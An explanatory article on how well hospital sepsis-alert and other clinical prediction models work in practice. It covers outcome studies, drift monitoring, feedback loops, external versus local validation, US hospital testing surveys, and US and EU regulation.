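### Whether sepsis alerts help patients

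An accurate alert doesn't help patients if staff ignore it or were about to treat them anyway, and a less accurate one can help if it makes staff look at a patient sooner. Only a study of patients' outcomes can measure the benefit, and such studies are rare. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a commentary, notes that few medical AI models have gone beyond tests on past records, and that even fewer have shown a meaningful benefit in randomised trials.

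Some of the most detailed evidence is for COMPOSER, a deep learning model for predicting sepsis from the University of California San Diego. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied two emergency departments where COMPOSER alerted nurses, who decided whether to call a doctor. They compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the alerts started and 1,152 from the 145 days after.

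| | Before the alert | Expected without the alert | Observed with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Patients who received the full set of recommended early treatments | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Average rise in SOFA score over 72 hours | 3.71 | 3.71 | 3.56 |

The middle column comes from a statistical model that projected earlier trends forward. By that estimate, the alert lowered the death rate by 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 fewer deaths in five months.

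The evidence for fewer deaths is weaker than that interval suggests. The observed death rate fell by only 0.8 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More than half of the estimated effect depends on the projection that deaths would otherwise have risen. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

The alert may also have changed who counted as a case. Sepsis cases rose from about 7.2 a day to 7.9. If the alert prompted staff to order more cultures and antibiotics for milder infections, the death rate among sepsis cases would fall even if the alert saved no one. However, at the onset of sepsis, patients were about equally ill in both periods, and the later period was mostly winter, when infections are more common.

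Nurses responded to about 55% of the alerts by saying they would notify a doctor immediately, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. The alert could plausibly help this way, but nurses may have called doctors about the patients who looked sickest, whom doctors would have treated quickly anyway. Boussina and colleagues did not study patients without sepsis, so their results would not include any harm from unnecessary antibiotics.

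They also summarise earlier studies of other alerts. In a randomised trial of 142 patients, a machine learning alert reduced deaths and shortened stays. At five hospitals that used the TREWS alert, fewer patients died and patients had less organ failure when a clinician confirmed the alert. That study was not randomised, and clinicians may confirm alerts faster for patients whose sepsis is easier to recognise and treat.

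The Epic score is the clearest case of a model with modest accuracy that may have helped patients. Its AUROC was low in external tests, yet in a small randomised quality improvement project at one centre, patients whose care included the score had more days alive and out of hospital over 28 days. Randomisation makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. But Boussina and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown the same result more widely, and one small project cannot establish that hospitals in general would benefit.

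A model can also be accurate and do harm. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors limit treatment because of the prediction, and the patient dies. The prediction would look correct in the hospital's records. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* and argue for judging models by their effect on decisions and patients as well as by their accuracy.

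Both San Diego emergency departments switched on the alert, so the researchers had no comparison group from the same months. A hospital with several wards can create one by switching an alert on in a few wards at a time, in random order. It can then compare patients on wards with the alert to patients on wards without it in the same season.

### Watching for drift

A model's accuracy can change after the hospital switches it on. Van Calster and colleagues cite kidney injury models that researchers built from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested every year until 2012. The AUROC stayed at around 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated risk. Over the same years, the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, patients became older, and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes.

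Drift can also be too slow to see in a short study. Dutta and colleagues calculated version 2's AUROC for each week of their test and found no decline, but the test lasted less than six months.

Other changes happen overnight, such as a new laboratory analyser or a software update that renames a field. Yet according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, most AI tools in clinical use are not systematically re-evaluated. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

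A hospital can monitor the model's inputs and scores without waiting to learn which patients had the condition. For example, a daily count of blank entries for each input can reveal a disconnected field within a day. The hospital can also use control charts, which plot a measure over time and flag values outside its usual range, often set at three standard errors either side of the normal value.

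Suppose a hospital has 1,200 adult encounters a month, 36 of them with sepsis, and its alert flags 10% of patients and catches 60% of sepsis cases. A monthly chart of the share of patients flagged would signal if that share fell below 7.4% or rose above 12.6%, so it would catch a broken input fairly quickly. A monthly chart of sensitivity would not signal until sensitivity fell below 36%, or below 46% if each point covered three months of cases. A small hospital could therefore lose a large part of its alert's sensitivity before the chart clearly signaled a problem.

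Some outcomes also take a long time to appear. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier outcome as a warning sign. A hospital that uses a model of 30-day survival could monitor how well the model predicts survival to day 5.

Sources disagree about when to update a model. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (2021) argues for monitoring models constantly and updating them regularly, instead of repairing them after accuracy has declined. The Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, proposes retesting devices at intervals that lengthen if their output stays stable. Constant updating keeps a model current, but the hospital has to test every new version. *Fixing the Leaky Pipe* adds that recalibrating to local outcomes can build existing inequalities in care into the predictions.

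### When a successful alert looks like a failure

If an alert leads staff to treat a patient early enough to prevent the outcome, it will be recorded as a false alarm. In the earlier example of 1,000 inpatients, the model flagged 135, of whom 42 would have developed sepsis. If treatment prevented sepsis in 21 of those 42, the records would show 21 correct alerts instead of 42.

| | Without treatment prompted by the alert | In the hospital's records |
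|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 70 | 49 |
| True alerts | 42 | 21 |
| False alerts | 93 | 114 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| Positive predictive value | 31% | 16% |
| Sepsis among unflagged patients | 28 of 865 | 28 of 865 |

When doctors act on a model's alerts and prevent bad outcomes, the model can look less accurate even though its accuracy has not changed, and the hospital may switch it off as a result. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, showed this with a published model. They took patients the model had flagged but doctors had not treated, then simulated treating some of them and preventing some of their bad outcomes. The model's apparent AUROC fell as treatment became more frequent and more effective. In a separate simulation, raising the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points made sensitivity look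 about 40% lower than it was and positive predictive value about 65% lower.

Retraining on these records can make matters worse. The new version would learn that patients with the warning signs usually stay well, give them lower scores, and stop alerting staff to the kind of patients the old version had helped. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) call such loops an under-recognised threat to a model's validity.

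Ansari and colleagues compare several ways to measure the accuracy of a model that is already in use.

| Method | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|
| Withhold scores from a random group of patients and test the model on them | Those patients may miss a useful warning |
| Track patients' outcomes instead of accuracy | Outcomes may stay the same because staff distrust the alert or have no effective treatment, and may improve for unrelated reasons |
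| Add treatment to the model as an input | It works only if the model includes everything that affects both treatment and outcome, and can otherwise increase the error |
| Test statistically for a change in calibration or predictive values | The tests do not measure the size of the change, and some work less well when staff trust the model more |
| Estimate how many cases the alert prevented and correct for them | It needs a reliable estimate of how well the treatment works |

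Withholding scores for some patients gives the most direct answer, but a small hospital would have to do this for many patients. At 40 adult encounters a day and 3% prevalence, a group of 5% of patients would include about 22 cases a year. To reach 100 cases in a year, the hospital would have to withhold scores for almost a quarter of all patients.

Ansari and colleagues favour the correction in the last row. It uses the change in prevalence caused by the alert, which is −0.021 in the example (from 7.0% to 4.9%):

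corrected PPV = observed PPV − (change in prevalence / share of patients flagged)

This gives 0.156 + 0.021 / 0.135, or 31%, the true value. A similar formula restores the sensitivity to 60%.

A real hospital cannot observe the change in prevalence, because it doesn't know how many patients would have developed sepsis without the alert. It can estimate the change by multiplying the effect of treatment by the rise in the share of patients treated. If treatment lowers a patient's risk by 30 percentage points, and the share treated rises from 10% to 17%, the change is −0.30 × 0.07 = −0.021, a fall of 2.1 percentage points.

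In the simulations, the corrected sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value closely matched the true ones. In practice, the estimate of the treatment's effect could be wrong, because doctors choose whom to treat for reasons that the records may not include. The method also assumes one yes-or-no alert per patient, so it does not directly apply to a sepsis score recalculated every 15 minutes.

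The rate of sepsis among unflagged patients is simpler to monitor, because no alert affected their care. It stays valid only if staff see only the alerts, since looking up an unflagged patient's score may also influence that patient's treatment.

### Models that decline to give a score

Another safeguard is to withhold the model's score for patients who are too unlike those in its training data. COMPOSER does this with conformal prediction, which compares each new patient with the training patients and marks the case "indeterminate" if the difference is too large. The cause may be a rare combination of illnesses or a data entry error, such as a temperature recorded in the wrong units.

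Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, developed the method with data on 515,720 patients from two US health systems. Boussina and colleagues report that it cut false alarms by 75%. In the San Diego emergency departments, COMPOSER produced about 235 alerts a month, or fewer than two per nurse. The departments saw about 240 patients with sepsis a month, but the similar totals do not show how many alerts were correct. The team that built the model produced this evidence, and the study of patient outcomes cannot separate the effect of withholding scores from that of the rest of the alert system.

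A model that gives no score to unusual patients may miss some who are very sick. If it leaves 10% of patients with sepsis unscored and flags 60% of the rest, it catches 54% of all cases. A hospital should ask for the figure that includes unscored patients, and make sure that staff do not read "indeterminate" as "low risk". It should also check whether the model leaves some groups, such as very old patients, unscored more often. A sudden rise in the share of unscored patients can be an early sign of drift.

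Newer systems send some uncertain cases for a second check. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system for early sepsis prediction* describes a version of COMPOSER that does this when a score falls in a range where predictions are unreliable. A language model then considers 19 possible diagnoses, including conditions that resemble sepsis, such as heart failure and pulmonary embolism. In radiology, Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes a monitor that tells the radiologist how much confidence to place in each result. Stanford HAI also notes that unnecessary warnings could increase the radiologist's mental workload and reduce trust in the system.

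### What one external test proves

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever "validated", because patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time. Collins and colleagues object to the word too, since readers may wrongly take it as approval for clinical use. Van Calster and colleagues want more external tests, at many sites, so that hospitals can see how much a model's accuracy varies.

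Researchers tested a model that predicts death from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77, and the researchers estimated that it would fall between 0.63 and 0.87 at most new sites. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths averaged 0.65, but the expected range at a new site was 0.23 to 1.89. A new hospital could therefore have about a quarter as many deaths as the model predicted, or nearly twice as many. A single external test could have given results anywhere in these ranges.

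Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, go further and propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it, and repeat the test at intervals. They argue that researchers often choose external datasets for their availability, and that tests on these datasets cannot measure how useful a model will be with a particular hospital's staff and routines. They write that if a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. They see Epic's decision to tune its sepsis model to each hospital as a sign that the industry has already accepted their view.

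The case for local testing is strongest for models whose inputs reflect how staff work, such as the timing of laboratory tests. It is a weaker argument for dropping external tests altogether. A hospital needs some evidence to decide which models to test locally, and a small hospital may wait years for enough cases to run a precise test. A model that repeats the hospital's own mistakes can also pass a local test but fail an external one.

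Many reviewers still treat external validation as essential. *Prediction models for immune checkpoint inhibitor-related cardiovascular toxicity* calls it a prerequisite for widespread use. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models for outcomes of peritoneal dialysis-related peritonitis* asks for both independent external validation on new patients and proof of better patient outcomes, and reports that no model met its standards. But *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* points out that an external test on past records cannot show whether a model's inputs will be available at the bedside or whether clinicians will act on its predictions.

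The study of liver surgery patients by Bertsimas and colleagues shows how much the choice of test site matters. They trained models on patients from Johns Hopkins Hospital, 22% of whom were alive without a recurrence five years after surgery. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was below 10 percentage points in Rotterdam and Yokohama, where the five-year figures were similar (25% and 24%), but almost 35 points in Graz, where the figure was 62%. A developer who tested the models only in Rotterdam and Yokohama could have reported two successful external validations and concluded that the models would work anywhere.

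All six groups came from academic centres and had the same disease, and some were small (117 surgery-only patients in Yokohama). Much of the error in Graz probably came from its lower recurrence rate, and a hospital could partly correct that part of the error by shifting the intercept. The result supports Van Calster's view more than Youssef's, because only an external test at a different kind of hospital exposed the problem. A hospital that reads that a model has passed an external test should check whether the test site's patients and outcome rates were closer to the developer's or to its own.

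## Who does the testing and what the rules require

Neither US federal rules nor the EU's AI Act require a hospital to test a prediction model on its own patients before using it. Most US hospitals that use such models say they test at least some of them. The hospitals with the fewest staff and patients test least, although their patients are often the least like those whose data the developer used to build the model.

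### How many hospitals test their models

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey that 2,425 hospitals answered. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias, such as more false alerts in one racial group than another. Testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a health system.

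*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports the next year's survey. By 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive models, and 82% of those had tested at least some of them for accuracy, up from 80% in 2023. The share that had tested most or all of their models rose from 63% to 71%. Nong and colleagues' figure of 61% for 2023 probably includes only hospitals that tested most or all of their models.

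The table gives the 2024 figures by type of hospital. The last three columns cover only hospitals with models and show the share that did each check on most or all of their models.

| Hospitals | Use predictive models | Test accuracy | Test for bias | Monitor after switching on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
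| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a health system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |

Accuracy testing differs more by health system membership than by hospital size. The gap is 35 percentage points between system and independent hospitals, and 9 points between the largest and smallest hospitals. The gap between system and independent hospitals widened in 2024, because testing rose from 66% to 76% at system hospitals and stayed roughly level at independent ones (44% and 41%).

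Independent hospitals are also less likely to use models (37%, compared with 86% of hospitals in systems), which limits the number of patients exposed to untested ones. Among hospitals that use models, 59% of independent hospitals and 24% of those in systems don't report accuracy tests on most of their models. These hospitals make up about 22% of all independent hospitals and 21% of all hospitals in systems.

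In 2024, 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, even though the person answering was usually the chief information officer. If the 15% and the 82% that reported testing are shares of the same total, as the figures suggest, only about 3% reported no testing.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports on a slightly broader group of hospitals in the same survey. Of these, 47% carried out all three checks on most or all of their models, and 33% carried out none of the three on that many.

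These surveys probably overstate how common local validation is. The question covered tests using data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital could answer yes if its parent system had tested the model only at a large city hospital. Hospitals within a system can be very different, as they are at Mass General Brigham and Emory. The survey had no questions about how many patients a test included, which outcome definition it used or whether it took place before the alerts went live. About half of hospitals responded, and those with an active testing programme may have been more willing to answer.

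### Why small hospitals test less

Testing a model locally requires someone who can extract records, apply an outcome definition and calculate accuracy by encounter and by prediction. Nong and colleagues think that hospitals that build models test more because building and testing need similar skills. Among hospitals with models, 23% of independent hospitals had built any themselves, compared with 55% of those in hospital systems. Critical access hospitals, which are small and far from other hospitals, rely most on their record-system vendor, and 90% of those with models had at least one from that vendor.

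Small hospitals also have too few cases. In the Mass General Brigham study, the two critical access hospitals together recorded 102 sepsis cases under Sepsis-3 in five and a half months, about nine a month each. At that rate, one hospital would need 11 months to reach 100 cases. Under the Adult Sepsis Event definition, which found 31 cases at the two hospitals, it would need about three years.

Access to data can also be an obstacle, because some scores run only inside the supplier's system. The contract may not require the supplier to help with a test, or the supplier may charge for that help. Large hospital systems can negotiate these terms more easily than a 25-bed hospital can, and they can spread the cost of one analyst over many sites.

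The same staff now have other software to check. Everson and colleagues reported that by 2024, 31.5% of hospitals had a language model built into their record system, and another 24.7% planned to add one within a year.

### Where a test can fall between the parties

Suppose a company sells a sepsis model that runs inside another company's record system, and a rural hospital starts using it. The company tested the model at three academic hospitals. The record-system vendor checked that the score appears on the right screen. The rural hospital's parent system tested the model at its main site and set a threshold there. If the model counts as a medical device, the regulator reviewed the company's study. Each check was reasonable, but nobody has measured how many of the rural hospital's alerts are right.

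Each party also has something the others need. The supplier knows the training data and outcome definition, the vendor knows how blank fields reach the model, and the hospital has the patients and decides who responds to an alert. The 2021 dispute over version 1 of the Epic score was partly about the alert threshold, which Epic considered the customer's job to tune.

Responsibility can also be unclear within a hospital. In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals with models named more than one group as accountable for evaluating them, and 13% named all five listed groups. Hospitals most often named a committee for predictive models (66%), followed by department heads (60%). Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where operating staff, risk managers and auditors check a model in turn. That arrangement works only if each group has a separate task. The survey covered who was accountable, not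 who does the work, so a hospital could name all five groups even if no one runs the test.

### The US rule on information about models

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the federal certification programme for record systems. Hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's Promoting Interoperability Program, which affects their payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals reported having certified software, so a condition of certification affects almost every US hospital.

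ONC's HTI-1 rule required developers to supply a set of facts, often called a model card, about each predictive tool by the end of 2024. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the tool's output, intended use, out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data, all in plain language that users can access from the software. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the requirement covered tools supplied as part of certified software. It did not cover models that a hospital bought separately from another company.

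HTI-1 did not require a local test. The model card had an entry for the tool's validity in local data, but the developer could mark this information as unavailable. The card did give a hospital some of the facts it needs to judge how far its patients differ from the developer's.

ONC has now withdrawn most of this. In December 2025 it proposed removing the model card, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement unchanged, as TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports. ONC published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. It removed the model card requirement but abandoned many of the other proposed cuts after public comment, removing 14 certification criteria instead of 34.

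From 28 December 2026, developers of certified software no longer have to supply the model card, let hospitals view and edit it, or follow the rule's risk-management steps for predictive tools. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that ONC justified the change by citing developers' statements that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Low use by clinicians is weak evidence that the information was useless, because a nurse answering an alert has no reason to read about the training data, but a committee choosing a model might read it once and reject the product.

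ONC also argues that reducing these costs leaves developers more time to work on what customers want. It expects developers to put the savings into new technology instead of lowering prices. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) says that providers had warned ONC they would have to check and negotiate for features that certification used to guarantee, and it advises them to review their contracts. A hospital buying a predictive model can write its questions for the supplier into the purchase agreement. Small systems already test the least and will find this harder than large ones, so they lose the most from the change.

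### The FDA's position

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions. It must not analyse images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, must advise a health professional, and must let that professional review the basis for the advice rather than rely mainly on the software.

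A chest X-ray classifier fails the first condition, so it normally needs FDA authorisation. Sepsis scores are harder to classify. FDA guidance from 2022 treated software that alerts staff to a time-critical condition such as sepsis as a device, but hundreds of hospitals were already using scores that were built into their record systems and had no FDA authorisation. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed parts of that guidance, including its treatment of software that gives a single recommendation.

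When the FDA authorises a model, it reviews the developer's evidence, which may come from several hospitals. It does not require each hospital that buys the model to test it. Authorisation is better evidence than marketing material, but as with any external test, the model may perform worse at a hospital where it wasn't tested.

Changes after authorisation raise a separate problem, because a retrained model is in effect a new one. The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan can include versions adapted to individual hospitals, which the manufacturer would then have to test as the plan describes. This is the closest the FDA's rules come to requiring a local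 test, but it applies only to manufacturers that choose such a plan, and not to scores that the FDA does not treat as devices.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes most software that diagnoses disease as high-risk, because such software already needs an outside assessment as a medical device. Under Article 10, training and test data must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, as far as the system's purpose requires. This rule makes sense because a model built on American intensive care patients may not suit a Spanish emergency department.

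However, the duty falls on the supplier, and "setting" need not mean one hospital. A supplier could reasonably argue that data from several European hospitals represent the setting of them all. Under the Act, hospitals must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and, where they control the input data, make sure those data are relevant and representative. Monitoring may reveal a failure once the model is in use, but the Act does not require a hospital to measure accuracy on its own patients before using the model.

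These duties do not yet apply. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists directly, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices.

### Reporting standards and appraisal tools

TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 reporting guideline, lists 27 items that a study of a prediction model should report, including the source of the patients, the outcome definition and the accuracy measures. Wong and colleagues followed it in their study of version 2 of the Epic score. They reported the share of sepsis cases that the blood-count rule removed at each site, which a less complete report might have left out.

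Following the guideline makes a weak study easier to recognise but does not improve it. A developer could report all 27 items for a model tested on 39 cases. The guideline is also voluntary and covers only published studies, which many products do not have.

PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is a tool for judging studies of prediction models. A reviewer answers 16 questions about how the developers built the model and 18 about how they tested it, covering the patients, inputs, outcome and analysis. The reviewer then rates the risk of bias in the test and how applicable the study is to the reviewer's question. A hospital can frame that question around its own patients and use the applicability rating as a structured way to compare itself with the developer's hospitals.

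The earlier version of the tool often finds problems. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, a systematic review, found that risk of bias was common, particularly in the analysis, and that a good AUROC alone did not show that a model was ready for use. Appraisal requires a trained reviewer's judgement, so two people may rate the same study differently. It also can't detect a data field that a hospital has connected wrongly. A hospital with no analyst would use appraisal mainly to rule out poor models before paying for a test.

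### Shared laboratories and vendors' testing software

In 2023, a group that included academics and federal officials proposed a national network of laboratories to test health AI. Michael Pencina, a member of the group, had also co-written the argument for replacing external validation with recurring local tests. The Coalition for Health AI, an organization of health systems and technology companies, took up the idea of a laboratory network.

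A laboratory with records from many hospitals could test a model once on thousands of cases, apply the same outcome definition to competing products and report results separately for rural and academic hospitals. A critical access hospital that needs 11 months to collect 100 cases would benefit most.

But a laboratory's test is still external. Each of the four health systems in Wong's study needed a different threshold for version 2 of the Epic score, so a fifth hospital could not choose its own threshold from their results. The laboratory's records would not show whether data from that hospital's oxygen field reach the model. Laboratories may also depend on fees from the companies whose products they test, or belong to large medical centres that sell their own models.

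Vendors offer testing software that runs on the hospital's own records. The software deals with the shortage of staff more directly than a laboratory does, because it calculates the accuracy measures itself. Epic released one such package, Seismometer, as open-source code in 2024, so anyone can inspect it for errors.

Because the company selling the model also shapes the test, a default setting could count scores produced after a doctor had ordered antibiotics. This would inflate the AUROC even if the arithmetic were correct. A hospital should therefore choose its own outcome definition and cut-off time, and check a sample of cases by hand.

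The survey results are consistent with such tools helping but do not prove it. Among hospitals with models, 80% of those using the market-leading record system tested most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 52% of those using other systems. This comparison does not adjust for differences between the hospitals, and the market leader's customers may be larger, richer or more likely to belong to a health system.

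### Vendors and their critics

Vendors argue that accuracy in use depends on the hospital, because only the hospital can set the threshold, choose who gets the alert and decide what they do about it. Epic also points to the documentation and local validation advice it gives customers. When each hospital trains a model on its own data, no single accuracy figure could be right for every hospital.

This argument is sound but incomplete. A hospital that skips the local test can't blame the supplier for every false alert. But the supplier also sells to hospitals that it knows have no one to run the test, and telling them to validate doesn't give them the staff or cases they need to do it. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them.

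Critics want more of the evidence made public, because outside researchers can't read documentation meant for customers. Wong and colleagues had to cite a video meeting with two Epic employees for the developer's own accuracy figures on version 2. Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) stressed the importance of external validation in *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, a commentary that accompanied the 2021 Michigan study. External validation of version 1 came three years after its release.

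Some critics go further and ask for open models, whose formula and weights anyone can use. EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model, has a public formula, and Wessler and colleagues found 94 external tests of it. Patel and colleagues could pool only three studies of version 1 of the Epic score. EuroSCORE is also much older and needs fewer inputs, so openness explains only part of the difference. But researchers can test an open model without asking the company that made it.

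Open models still need someone to connect the inputs, update the weights and take responsibility for errors, and a hospital that can't test a vendor's model may struggle to maintain a free one. A company that has to publish its weights may also invest less in improving them. Hospitals could get much of the benefit without open weights if their contracts let them test the model on past patients, run it silently on current ones and publish the results.
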